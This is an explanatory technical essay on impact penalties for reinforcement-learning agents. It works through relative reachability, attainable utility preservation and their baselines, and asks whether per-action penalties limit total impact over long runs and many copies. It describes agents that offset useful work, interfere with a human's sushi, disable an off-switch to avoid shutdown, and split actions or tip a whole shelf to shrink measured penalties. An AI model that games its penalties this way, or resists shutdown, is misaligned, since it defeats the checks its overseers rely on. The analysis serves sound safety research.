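# Whether per-action impact penalties limit total impact over long action sequences and many AI copies

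## How impact penalties work and what it would mean for them to add up

An impact penalty is a deduction from an artificial agent's reward for changing the world more than its task requires. It is one proposed remedy for the side-effects problem, which arises because an agent rewarded only for its task has no reason to avoid damaging anything else. The usual example is a cleaning robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands on the shortest route, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward does not depend on the vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) notes that a designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it. Because designers cannot anticipate every side effect, the paper suggests penalising "change to the environment" in general, or giving the agent a limited budget of impact.

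The best-known penalties that followed apply to each action separately. That works well enough for a robot that crosses one room. But an agent that acts thousands of times, or runs in many copies, receives many small penalties, and it is far from obvious that the total effect will be small.

### The setting and the general formula

Impact penalties come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At time step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$. The agent takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. A reward $k$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The no-op, written $\varnothing$, is the action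 of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

Their general formula for a penalised reward is

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the state to which the actual state is compared. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the two into a number, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that number weighs against the task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that side-effects research does not use the baseline as a standard for how well the agent performs.

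Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette to explain why one would subtract a penalty rather than forbid irreversible change. An agent can cross a room without breaking a vase if it takes slightly longer, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban would rule out the omelette however high its reward. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette.

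### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began. This works well if nothing but the agent ever moves, but when other people are present it produces what Krakovna and colleagues call interference. In their small grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry human. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. Once the human eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent penalized for every departure from that state has an incentive to take the sushi off the belt. Agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility as the deviation measure (both defined below) did so.

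The inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, removes this motive. The human eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. But this baseline creates a different problem, which the literature calls offsetting. Suppose a vase is on the belt and will break if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. Had the agent never acted, the vase would have broken, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. In an episode of 20 steps, an agent that rescues the vase on step 5 is penalized on that step and on each of the 15 that follow. It can reduce the total penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight variants of the deviation measure with this baseline, and with five of them the agent put the vase back.

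*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, so it is reset at every step. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward for doing so, and afterwards the intact vase is part of the baseline. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues added inaction rollouts, which forecast what happens if the agent then stops, to catch delayed effects. With this addition, all eight variants using the stepwise baseline behaved well in the belt experiment.

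The stepwise baseline has since become common. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) adopted it in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* for an agent that must decide when to smash a water vat. Their reason was also that a single action should not be penalised repeatedly. In their simplest test, with nobody trapped in the vat, an agent trained on the task reward alone left about 4 per cent of vats standing, compared with more than 99 per cent when the penalty was added.

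It also has drawbacks, because an owner would want some offsetting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, retell the case of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write that undoing a recent change is often good manners, but undoing an old one may hurt people who have since made plans around it.

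Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing for one step at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that, oddly, the agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

For long runs, the main drawback of the stepwise baseline is that it never compares the final world with the world in which the agent never acted. The inaction baseline makes that comparison in the last penalty of a run, so despite its other problems, it measures the agent's whole effect. The stepwise baseline measures only the difference between acting and not acting at each step, so any conclusion about total impact has to come from adding up those differences.

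### Two deviation measures

An obvious measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of its own. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state three steps away has reachability 0.97; a state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, only the chance of ever getting there counts.

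One minus the reachability of the baseline gives a penalty, but a crude one. Any irreversible act brings the maximum charge of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase would pay no more had it broken a hundred. Relative reachability repairs this by looking at all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} \max\big(0,\, R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\big).$$

This is the average loss, over all $n$ possible states $y$, in how easily the agent can reach $y$. In another of their grid worlds, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner puts far more states out of reach than pushing it to one side. Agents given the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer route that kept the box out of the corner, but agents given the plain unreachability penalty did not.

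The other measure replaces states with goals. An auxiliary reward is a reward function that serves only to measure impact and has no part in the agent's task. The attainable utility $V_r(s)$ is the most reward an agent could collect from state $s$ under reward function $r$. For a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary rewards, the measure is the average absolute change:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|.$$

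Both formulas are weighted sums of differences in value,

$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big),$$

where $x$ runs over states in one case and over reward functions in the other. The difference that matters most for what follows lies in $f$. Relative reachability uses $f(z) = \max(z, 0)$, so only losses cost anything. Attainable utility uses $f(z) = |z|$, so gains cost as much as losses.

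Turner and colleagues use the example of an off-switch to defend penalizing an agent for becoming more capable. Suppose that doing nothing leads to shutdown. An agent that is off can't achieve any of the auxiliary goals, so avoiding shutdown leaves it far more able to achieve them than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. In their test, the versions that counted only losses disabled the off-switch, while the full method, looking several steps ahead, left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalizing gains can also get in the way of desirable change. Tong and colleagues instead count only losses.

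The method Turner and colleagues built on this measure is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. They write it with $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, the most discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary reward $R_i$ if it takes action $a$ now and from then on does its best for $R_i$. The penalty for an action is its summed distance from the no-op,

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

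and the agent receives

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{SCALE}(s)}\,\text{PENALTY}(s,a), \qquad \text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing).$$

The factor $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$ above. The units of a reward function are arbitrary, so dividing by SCALE turns the penalty into a proportion. A ratio of 0.01 means that an action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals by one per cent of what that ability would be after a no-op. Ending the episode removes that ability, so the ratio is 1. In the grid worlds where finishing the task earned a reward of 1, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished. The agent recomputes SCALE in each state, which becomes important once gains compound.

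The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, using 30 by default, and found that as few as five were enough. But their grid worlds were tiny, and no episode lasted more than 20 steps.

### Small charges, small sums and small effects

A designer who reports that an agent has low impact could mean any of three things. The per-step penalty could be small: the impact charge for any single action, $p_t = d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$ with the stepwise baseline. The summed penalty could be small:

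$$P = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} p_t.$$

Small total impact could also mean that the final world deviates little from the world in which the agent never acted. This deviation is $D = d(s_T;\, s_T^{(0)})$, where $s_T^{(0)}$ is the inaction baseline at the end of the run.

The sum $P$ leaves out the discount factor $\gamma$ because damage counts in full whenever it occurs. The agent does discount future penalties. With the value Turner and colleagues used, $\gamma = 0.996$, a penalty a thousand steps ahead counts for about 2 per cent of its full size in the agent's calculations, and a penalty of $c$ at every step for ever adds up to only $250c$.

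A room with two vases shows how the penalty for each action, the summed penalty and total impact relate. Suppose the room's state depends only on whether each vase is whole or broken, so there are four possible states, and the penalty is relative reachability with $\gamma_r = 1$. At the start the agent can reach all four states. Breaking one vase leaves two within reach, so the penalty is $2/4 = 0.5$. Breaking the other leaves one, so the penalty is $1/4 = 0.25$. The summed penalty is 0.75. This equals the total impact, which compares the one state still within reach with the four that would have been if the agent had broken neither vase.

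The same arithmetic shows that $D$ can give too little weight to later damage. In a room with many vases, each breakage halves the number of states still within reach, so the penalty halves each time. By the tenth vase it is below 0.001, and all the remaining vases together would add less than that. Total impact in this sense is therefore only as good a measure as $D$. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, which would help, but somebody has to supply the weights.

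The penalties can also add up to more than the total impact. An agent that carries a chair to the window and back may be penalized for changing attainable utility on both trips, even though the room ends up as it started. This is wasteful but leaves nobody worse off. The dangerous error is the opposite one, where the penalties add up to little but the world has changed a great deal.

A limit on the penalty per step does very little to limit total impact over a long run. If no step's penalty exceeds 0.01, the sum over 20 steps cannot exceed 0.2. Over 10,000 steps, the sum can reach 100, which is no constraint because relative reachability never exceeds 1.

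A designer can limit the sum directly. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an agent for each action with outside consequences, such as making a payment or sending an email. The charge is set by comparing the action's risk with that of a fixed safe default, such as saving the email as a draft. A gate lets an action through only if a cautious estimate of its charge fits within the remaining budget. Chen proves that, as long as the estimates are high enough, the charges for the actions let through never exceed the starting budget in total. This limit on the sum does not by itself limit how far the final world lies from the one in which the agent did nothing, because that depends on whether the charges cover everything the agent changed.

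Some penalties are designed to sum to the total impact. Naiff and Goel describe one in which the penalty for each action is the discounted deviation after the action minus the deviation before it. When these penalties are discounted and summed, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the deviation of the final state. But such a penalty reduces the running total whenever the agent moves back towards the baseline. If it is combined with the inaction baseline, the agent again has a motive to put the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability and AUP with the stepwise baseline never reduce the running total, and whether their sum reflects the total impact has to be checked case by case.

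For many copies of one agent, the summed penalty covers all the copies, and total impact is the difference between the final world and the one in which no copy ever acted. Each copy is penalized only for its marginal effect, which is the difference it makes given some assumption about what the others do. Two questions therefore apply to both long action sequences and many copies. When does a small penalty for each action guarantee a small summed penalty, and when does a small summed penalty guarantee a small total impact?

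These questions have become practical because agents now run for long periods and in large numbers. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models. If a hundred million copies each receive a penalty of one ten-millionth, the penalties add up to 10.

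## One plan cut into ever smaller steps

The summed penalty is easiest to compare with the total impact in a world that changes only when the agent acts. A closed room with a robot and some furniture is close to such a world. If the robot does nothing for a step, the room stays as it is, so the stepwise inaction baseline is the state before the last action. If the robot had never acted, the room would still be in its starting state $s_0$, so the inaction baseline is always $s_0$. In such a world, a small summed penalty guarantees a small total impact. The short proof of this fails if the world also changes by itself.

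### Why the sum cannot fall short of the total

For a single auxiliary reward $r$, the change in attainable utility over a run of $T$ steps is the sum of the changes at each step:

$$V_r(s_T) - V_r(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(V_r(s_{t+1}) - V_r(s_t)\big).$$

Some of these changes may be gains and others losses, in which case they partly cancel. The penalty takes the absolute value of each change before adding it, so nothing cancels:

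$$\big|V_r(s_T) - V_r(s_0)\big| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big|V_r(s_{t+1}) - V_r(s_t)\big|.$$

This is the triangle inequality. Averaging both sides over all the auxiliary rewards gives $D \le P$, where $D$ is the total impact and $P$ is the summed penalty.

Relative reachability needs a one-directional version, because only losses cost anything. Write $x_t$ for the loss at step $t$ in how easily the agent can reach some state $y$, with a gain counted as a negative loss. The total loss is the sum of the $x_t$. Replacing every negative term with zero can only raise that sum, so

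$$\max\Big(0, \sum_t x_t\Big) \;\le\; \sum_t \max(0, x_t).$$

Averaging over all states $y$ again gives $D \le P$.

Whether splitting a plan into smaller steps lowers its total penalty depends on how the penalty grows with the size of each change. Suppose a designer squared each change, as engineers often do with errors. An agent that made a change of 1 in a single action would incur a penalty of 1. If it made the same change in a thousand equal steps, each step would incur a penalty of 0.000001, for a total of 0.001. A penalty that ignored all changes below some threshold would be worse still, since the agent could keep every step below the threshold and incur no penalty.

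Whether the penalties limit total impact also depends on measuring every step in the same unit, which AUP's recalculated SCALE does not ensure, and on basing the penalty on the state the agent actually reaches. Turner and colleagues' version of AUP instead compares averages over an action's possible outcomes. Suppose an auxiliary reward has an attainable utility of 0.5 and the agent takes a gamble that leaves it at 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average is still 0.5, so AUP does not penalize the gamble, even though either outcome changes the attainable utility by 0.5. When outcomes are random, the sum of AUP's penalties therefore limits only the average change. Krakovna and colleagues' deviation measure uses the resulting state, so it would give a penalty of 0.5.

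### Opening a door, crossing a room and sitting down

*Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018), which presents an early version of AUP, gives the example of an agent that plans to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. The penalty for opening the door compares a future in which the agent does nothing for three steps with one in which it opens the door and then does nothing for two. The penalty for walking compares that second future with a third, in which the agent opens the door, walks, and then does nothing for one step. The penalty for sitting compares the third future with the completed plan. Each comparison starts where the previous one ended, so the triangle inequality applies to the chain.

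Suppose the attainable utility for a single auxiliary reward is 0.50 if the agent only waits, 0.60 if it opens the door, 0.45 if it also crosses the room and 0.40 once it has sat down. The penalties for the three actions are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.30, although the whole plan changes attainable utility by only 0.10. If the designer had treated opening the door and crossing the room as one action, the penalty for that action would have been 0.05 and the total would have been 0.10.

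Turner uses this pattern to answer a worry that most ways of dividing behaviour into actions would make the penalty too lenient. If a division is coarse enough that the penalties seem right, cutting it finer never lowers their sum, by the triangle inequality. Turner scales each penalty by the impact of a small reference action, making one paperclip. This remains a single action however finely the designer cuts the others, so the scaled sum can't fall either.

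### A cap on each step limits only the speed

None of this helps a designer who caps the penalty for each step but not the sum. If attainable utilities lie between 0 and 1, a cap of 0.001 per step no longer limits total impact after step 1,000, when the permitted sum reaches 1. To keep total impact within 0.1, the designer would need a cap of 0.00001 over 10,000 steps and 0.0000001 over a million.

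Smaller steps make this worse because each penalty shrinks, even though, as Turner argued, their sum doesn't. An action with a penalty of 0.01 breaks a cap of 0.001. If the same change is split into twenty equal parts, each has a penalty of 0.0005 and is allowed. An engineer who has the robot make ten decisions a second instead of one, and keeps the old cap, lets it change the room ten times as fast. An agent under a per-step cap can therefore gain a great deal by taking smaller steps, while an agent that weighs its reward against the sum of its penalties gains nothing.

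### Pacing back and forth

The summed penalty can also be far too large. Suppose a robot paces between two squares, with nothing else in its world, and the reachability discount $\gamma_r$ is 0.99. The square it stands on has reachability 1 and the other has 0.99. Each move lowers the reachability of the square it leaves by 0.01, and relative reachability averages this loss over the two states, giving a penalty of 0.005. After 10,000 moves the robot is back where it started, so its total impact is zero, but its summed penalty is 50. With attainable utility and one auxiliary reward for each square, the gain counts as well as the loss, so the penalty is 0.01 per move and the sum is 100.

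Overcounting can weaken the protection against real damage, because the designer may have to lower the penalty weight $\beta$ to get the robot to act at all. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 and takes 10,000 moves. Under relative reachability, the robot will do the task only if $\beta$ is below 0.02. At that weight, an irreversible act with a penalty of 0.5, such as breaking the first of two vases, reduces the robot's total by just 0.01, or one per cent of the task's reward.

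Errors in estimating the penalty add up in the same way. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents estimated reachability and attainable utility from the states they had come across. If such estimates produce a false penalty of 0.001 on average for harmless actions, 10,000 of those actions receive a total false penalty of 10. The errors can't cancel, because the formula never gives a negative penalty.

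Some useful plans also pass through a state that is much worse than the one they end in. A mechanic has to take an engine apart to replace a worn part. Turner lists this as an open problem, noting that some low-impact plans begin with high-impact steps and that an agent has to carry them out in a roundabout way.

One remedy is to set $\gamma_r$ to 1, which removes the penalty for reversible moves. This also helped in the conveyor-belt experiment, where Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with undiscounted, losses-only penalties did not put the rescued vase back even under the inaction baseline. Lifting the vase was reversible and incurred no penalty, so the agents had nothing to offset. The drawback is that a robot could move every item in a warehouse to the wrong shelf without penalty, since in principle it could move them all back.

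Undiscounted relative reachability has another advantage. If actions have predictable results and only the agent changes the world, any state it can reach after an action was also within reach before. Reachability therefore never rises, so there are no gains to leave out and the inequality becomes the equality $P = D$. The sum never exceeds 1, however many steps the agent takes, and it doesn't depend on how finely the path is divided.

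With any discounting, the sum of the per-action penalties only approximately matches total impact. In the two-vase example of Krakovna and colleagues, the penalty for breaking the first vase is $(1+\gamma_r)/4$, which is 0.4975 when $\gamma_r$ is 0.99. By the same formula, the penalty for breaking the second is 0.25. The sum is 0.7475, while total impact is 0.745. The sum is slightly higher because breaking the first vase brings the state "only the first vase broken" one step closer. The measure subtracts nothing for that, but it applies the full penalty when breaking the second vase makes that state unreachable.

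### Should the penalty depend on the size of a step?

It seems odd that the same walk across a room should receive a larger penalty because a programmer divided it into more actions. Turner reports that some people had suggested making the penalty independent of how finely actions are divided. Turner agrees that this makes intuitive sense but leaves open whether it is necessary.

The obvious solution is to penalize a whole plan at once, by comparing its end with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. But the agent may then abandon the plan halfway. In the door example, suppose sitting down earns a reward of 0.15. At the start, the penalty for the whole plan is 0.10, so the agent begins. Once the door is open, attainable utility is 0.60, and finishing the plan would lower it to 0.40, for a penalty of 0.20. The agent now prefers to stop, and leaves the door open for no reason.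 Turner calls this a failure of dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent doesn't expect to judge outcomes later as it judges them now. The designer could prevent it by continuing to compare with the world before the plan began, but that is the inaction baseline again, which brings back the motive to undo useful work. Turner penalizes actions individually to avoid both problems.

There is also an argument for fine steps. Turner proposes a check called intent verification, which would impose a prohibitive penalty on any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its goal than doing nothing would. The check is meant to catch tricks that serve only to lower the measured impact. An action as broad as "go to the store and buy food" can include such a trick and still pass the check. If the steps are small enough, Turner expects at least one of them to be useless for the task, and the check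 would catch it.

Dividing an action into smaller steps increases the summed penalty only when the smaller steps capture reversals in attainable utility that the larger ones missed. If attainable utility only rises or only falls during an action, dividing the action into a hundred steps adds nothing. If it changes smoothly, the sum soon levels off as the steps shrink, but if it fluctuates at every scale, the sum can grow without limit.

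A change of step size can also alter the attainable utilities themselves. Suppose the designer of the pacing robot divides each move into ten smaller steps and keeps the discount at 0.99 per step. The other square is now ten steps away, so its value falls from 0.99 to about 0.90, and the attainable utility penalty for crossing over rises from 0.01 to about 0.096. If the designer also changes the discount to the tenth root of 0.99, the penalty returns to 0.01. Turner noted that the utility functions may need to change with the length of a step, and later reported a tentative new version of the long-term penalty that seems to give the same total however one divides the actions.

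The step size also affects how well an agent learns, so designers can't choose it for the penalty alone. Policy gradient methods train an agent by repeatedly estimating which change in behaviour would raise the reward. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2021) proves that in some random environments the variance of this estimate can grow without limit as the time step approaches zero. If designers make the steps very short to suit the penalty, the agent may be unable to learn its task.

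### A room with a hundred vases

The two-vase example can be extended to any number of vases, and the penalty for later damage then depends heavily on the choice of deviation measure. The figures below are calculated from the published formulas, not taken from experiments.

With $n$ vases, each whole or broken, the room has $2^n$ possible states. The agent can break vases but not mend them. After it has broken $k-1$ of them, $2^{n-k+1}$ states remain within reach, and breaking one more halves that number. Under undiscounted relative reachability, the $k$-th vase therefore costs

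$$\frac{2^{n-k+1} - 2^{n-k}}{2^n} = 2^{-k}.$$

The penalty for the twentieth vase is only about one millionth, even though the penalties for $m$ vases add up to $1 - 2^{-m}$, which is exactly the total impact.

This matters most when the task itself requires some damage. Suppose the agent has to break ten of a hundred vases. Breaking the other ninety then adds less than 0.001 in total to its penalty, so the agent would smash them all for any shortcut worth more than 0.001$\beta$. Krakovna and colleagues say the penalty should keep growing as irreversible effects accumulate. Relative reachability has this property, but even an increase as small as the one for the twentieth vase is enough to satisfy it.

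An attainable utility penalty with one auxiliary reward per vase, worth 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, works much better. Each breakage lowers one of the $n$ attainable utilities from 1 to 0 and adds $1/n$ to the penalty. In a room with a hundred vases, each breakage adds 0.01, whether it is the first or the last, and the ninety unnecessary breakages add 0.9 in total. But the designer had to know that vases matter and how to count them, and impact penalties were supposed to make that kind of list unnecessary.

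Random auxiliary rewards, like those Turner and colleagues used in their small grid worlds, don't need a list. In this room, they put nearly all of the penalty on the last ten vases to break. Suppose each reward function gives every state a random value between 0 and 1, and attainable utility is the value of the best state still within reach. If $N$ states are within reach, the expected best value is $N/(N+1)$. $N$ is about $10^{30}$ with a hundred vases whole, and still over a million after eighty breakages. With that many states, there is always another almost as good as the best one, so breaking the first eighty vases adds a total of about one millionth to the penalty.

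Another option is a variant of relative reachability that Krakovna and colleagues propose for large worlds. It gives the agent partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target, equal to $e^{-\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the two states. If $\delta$ is the number of vases whose condition differs, the penalty per vase still falls steeply, from about 0.32 for the first to about 0.0002 for the twentieth. If each vase adds only 0.01 to the distance, the twentieth adds 91 per cent as much to the penalty as the first, and the hundredth 61 per cent. The measure can therefore treat vases nearly equally if someone supplies a suitable distance. Turner regards this requirement as a serious obstacle for relative reachability in general, because meeting it would take a sensible description of the world's states and a perfect measure of the distance between them.

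The plain unreachability measure has a different fault. With the stepwise baseline and no discounting, it gives a penalty of 1 to any action that can't be undone. The total penalty is therefore 100 for breaking a hundred vases one at a time, but only 1 for breaking them all in one action, such as tipping over the shelf.

| Penalty, with 100 vases | First vase | Twentieth vase | All 100, one at a time | All 100 in one action |
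|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | 0.5 | 0.000001 | just under 1 | just under 1 |
| Attainable utility, one reward per vase | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Attainable utility, random rewards | almost 0 | almost 0 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

The triangle inequality also holds for unreachability, since total impact by this measure is 1 and the per-action penalties never add up to less than that, but this doesn't help limit the damage. If the agent's task requires it to break two vases on a shelf of 100, breaking them separately incurs a total penalty of 2, while tipping over the whole shelf incurs a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to destroy the other 98 vases.

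## Effects that grow after the action is over

In a closed room that changes only when the robot acts, the robot's summed penalty is at least as large as its total impact. Most places also change on their own. Belts move, leaks spread, and wind comes in through an open door. An action can then do most of its damage after the step in which the robot takes it. By that time the stepwise inaction baseline includes the same damage, so later penalties don't count it.

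### The vase and the off-switch

Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end and breaks two steps later. Krakovna and colleagues use this example to show why comparing states one step after the action isn't enough. One step after the action, the vase is intact whether or not the agent moved it. When the vase breaks, it was already on the belt before the agent's last action, so it breaks in the baseline too, and the agent never receives a penalty for the breakage.

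Reachability and attainable utility make this problem worse, even though both depend on what the agent could do later. Both are calculated as if, from the next step on, the agent does its best to reach the state or collect the reward in question, and such an agent would take the vase off the belt in time. Under undiscounted relative reachability, a vase that the agent could still rescue therefore counts as perfectly safe.

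Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step in which the agent is on, so staying on for ever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996, and being off is worth nothing. Disabling the switch at step 1 should therefore incur a penalty of 250. But the one-step penalty compares this with doing nothing at step 1 and then pursuing the auxiliary reward, which means disabling the switch at step 2. Turner and colleagues put the resulting penalty at 1, though on their definition of the reward it should arguably be 0, since the agent stays on for ever either way. Dividing 1 by SCALE, which is about 249 here, leaves a penalty of 0.004 for escaping shutdown.

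### A disturbance that grows by one per cent per step

Some disturbances keep growing by themselves, as weeds do in a garden. Let $x_t$ be the size of such a disturbance at step $t$. It starts at zero, grows by 1 per cent per step, and the agent adds 0.001 at each of 300 steps:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.01\,x_t + 0.001.$$

If the deviation measure is simply the difference in $x$, each action has a penalty of 0.001, because doing nothing would have led to $1.01\,x_t$. The summed penalty is 0.3. Had the agent never acted, the disturbance would still be zero at the end, whereas it is actually

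$$x_{300} = 0.001 \times \frac{1.01^{300} - 1}{0.01} \approx 1.88.$$

These figures are calculated for illustration and don't come from an experiment. Total impact is more than six times the summed penalty. The agent's additions account for 0.3 of the total impact, and growth accounts for the other 1.58. None of the penalties includes that growth, because the agent's earlier additions also grow in the baseline.

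How far the sum can fall short depends on what the world does to a deviation that already exists. Let $D_t$ be the deviation from the inaction baseline after $t$ steps, and suppose that one step of doing nothing multiplies any deviation by at most $L$. Then $D_{t+1} \le L\,D_t + p_t$, and repeating this over the whole run gives

$$D_T \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L^{\,T-1-t}\, p_t.$$

With $L = 1$, this is the familiar guarantee that total impact doesn't exceed the summed penalty. With $L$ below 1, deviations fade and the sum overstates them. If the disturbance in the example shrank by 1 per cent per step, the penalties would still add up to 0.3 but the final deviation would be only 0.095. With $L$ above 1, the early actions matter most, and their weight rises exponentially with the length of the run. At 1 per cent growth per step, 1,000 steps produce a summed penalty of 1 and a deviation of about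 2,100.

### Judging every action at the same date

The penalties add up to the total impact if the agent judges all its actions by their effect at one fixed time. Before each action, it forecasts step 300 twice, once assuming it takes the action and then stops, and once assuming it stops immediately. The first addition of 0.001 has 299 steps to grow, so its penalty is 0.0196, while the last has none, so its penalty is 0.001. The 300 penalties add up to 1.88, which is exactly the total impact.

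This works in any world whose course the agent can predict. Let $F_t$ be the state forecast for the end date $T$ if the agent carries out its first $t$ actions and then does nothing. $F_0$ is the inaction baseline and $F_T$ is the actual final state. The penalty for each action compares $F_{t+1}$ with $F_t$, so the comparisons form an unbroken chain and the triangle inequality applies:

$$D = d(F_T; F_0) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d(F_{t+1}; F_t).$$

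The forecasts take a lot of computation, though. A run of 10,000 steps needs 10,000 forecasts averaging about 5,000 steps each, or about 50 million simulated steps. They also have to be accurate over long periods. If the agent predicts that the disturbance grows by 0.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it sets the first penalty about a quarter too low. Somebody also has to choose the date at which the forecasts end, since effects that arrive after it don't count.

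Impact penalties also work less well when an agent can accurately predict the distant future. Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, so a tiny disturbance leads to a completely different state. Nearly every action then has a large penalty, and the agent does nothing unless the designer lowers the penalty weight so far that it no longer prevents real damage. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. They argue that an impact measure should count only effects that are at least somewhat predictable.

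Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures. If the weather in a month's time is equally uncertain whether or not the agent acts, the two probability distributions are almost the same and the penalty is small. In 2021, they knew of no impact penalty that made this comparison.

### Inaction rollouts

The published methods also use inaction rollouts to forecast what happens if the agent stops, but they don't use a common end date. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step. This is simple to compute, but Krakovna and colleagues note that it misses any effects after that step. In the growth example, extending the forecast to nine steps after each action raises the summed penalty only from 0.30 to 0.33. Extending it to 300 steps raises the penalty to 5.94, far above the total impact, because the forecast then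 includes growth that would occur after the run has ended.

Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all future steps, giving later ones less weight. They define the rollout value of a state $s_t$ as

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\big),$$

where $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ further steps of doing nothing. The penalty is then the difference in rollout value between the actual state and the baseline. Let $I(s)$ stand for the state that follows $s$ after one no-op. The definition then implies $RV_x(s) = \gamma\,RV_x(I(s)) + (1-\gamma)\,V_x(s)$. The recursion printed in their paper multiplies both terms by $1-\gamma$, which must be a slip. In a world that never changes, the definition gives $V_x$ itself, whereas the printed version gives about a hundredth of it at $\gamma = 0.99$.

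Under this definition, the penalty for damage that arrives $h$ steps later is $\gamma^h$ times its full size. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a vase that breaks after two steps adds 98 per cent of its full penalty, but one that breaks after 300 steps adds only 5 per cent. Suppose an agent puts a hundred vases on belts, and each vase falls off the end and breaks after 300 steps. If there is one auxiliary reward per vase and the agent can rescue each vase until it falls, the summed penalty is 0.049, but the total impact once all the vases have broken is 1.

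The shortfall arises because the world drifts differently depending on whether the agent has acted. Write $g(s) = RV(I(s)) - RV(s)$ for the change in rollout value when the agent does nothing for one step. In a predictable world,

$$RV(s_T) - RV(s_T^{(0)}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[RV(s_{t+1}) - RV(I(s_t))\big] + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[g(s_t) - g(s_t^{(0)})\big].$$

The left side is the final difference between the actual world and the world in which the agent never acted. The agent's penalties are the absolute values of the terms in the first sum. The second sum is the difference in drift, which is not penalized. If the agent never acts, the vases stay on their shelf and nothing drifts. Once the agent has put them on belts, their rollout value falls a little at every step as they approach the ends of the belts.

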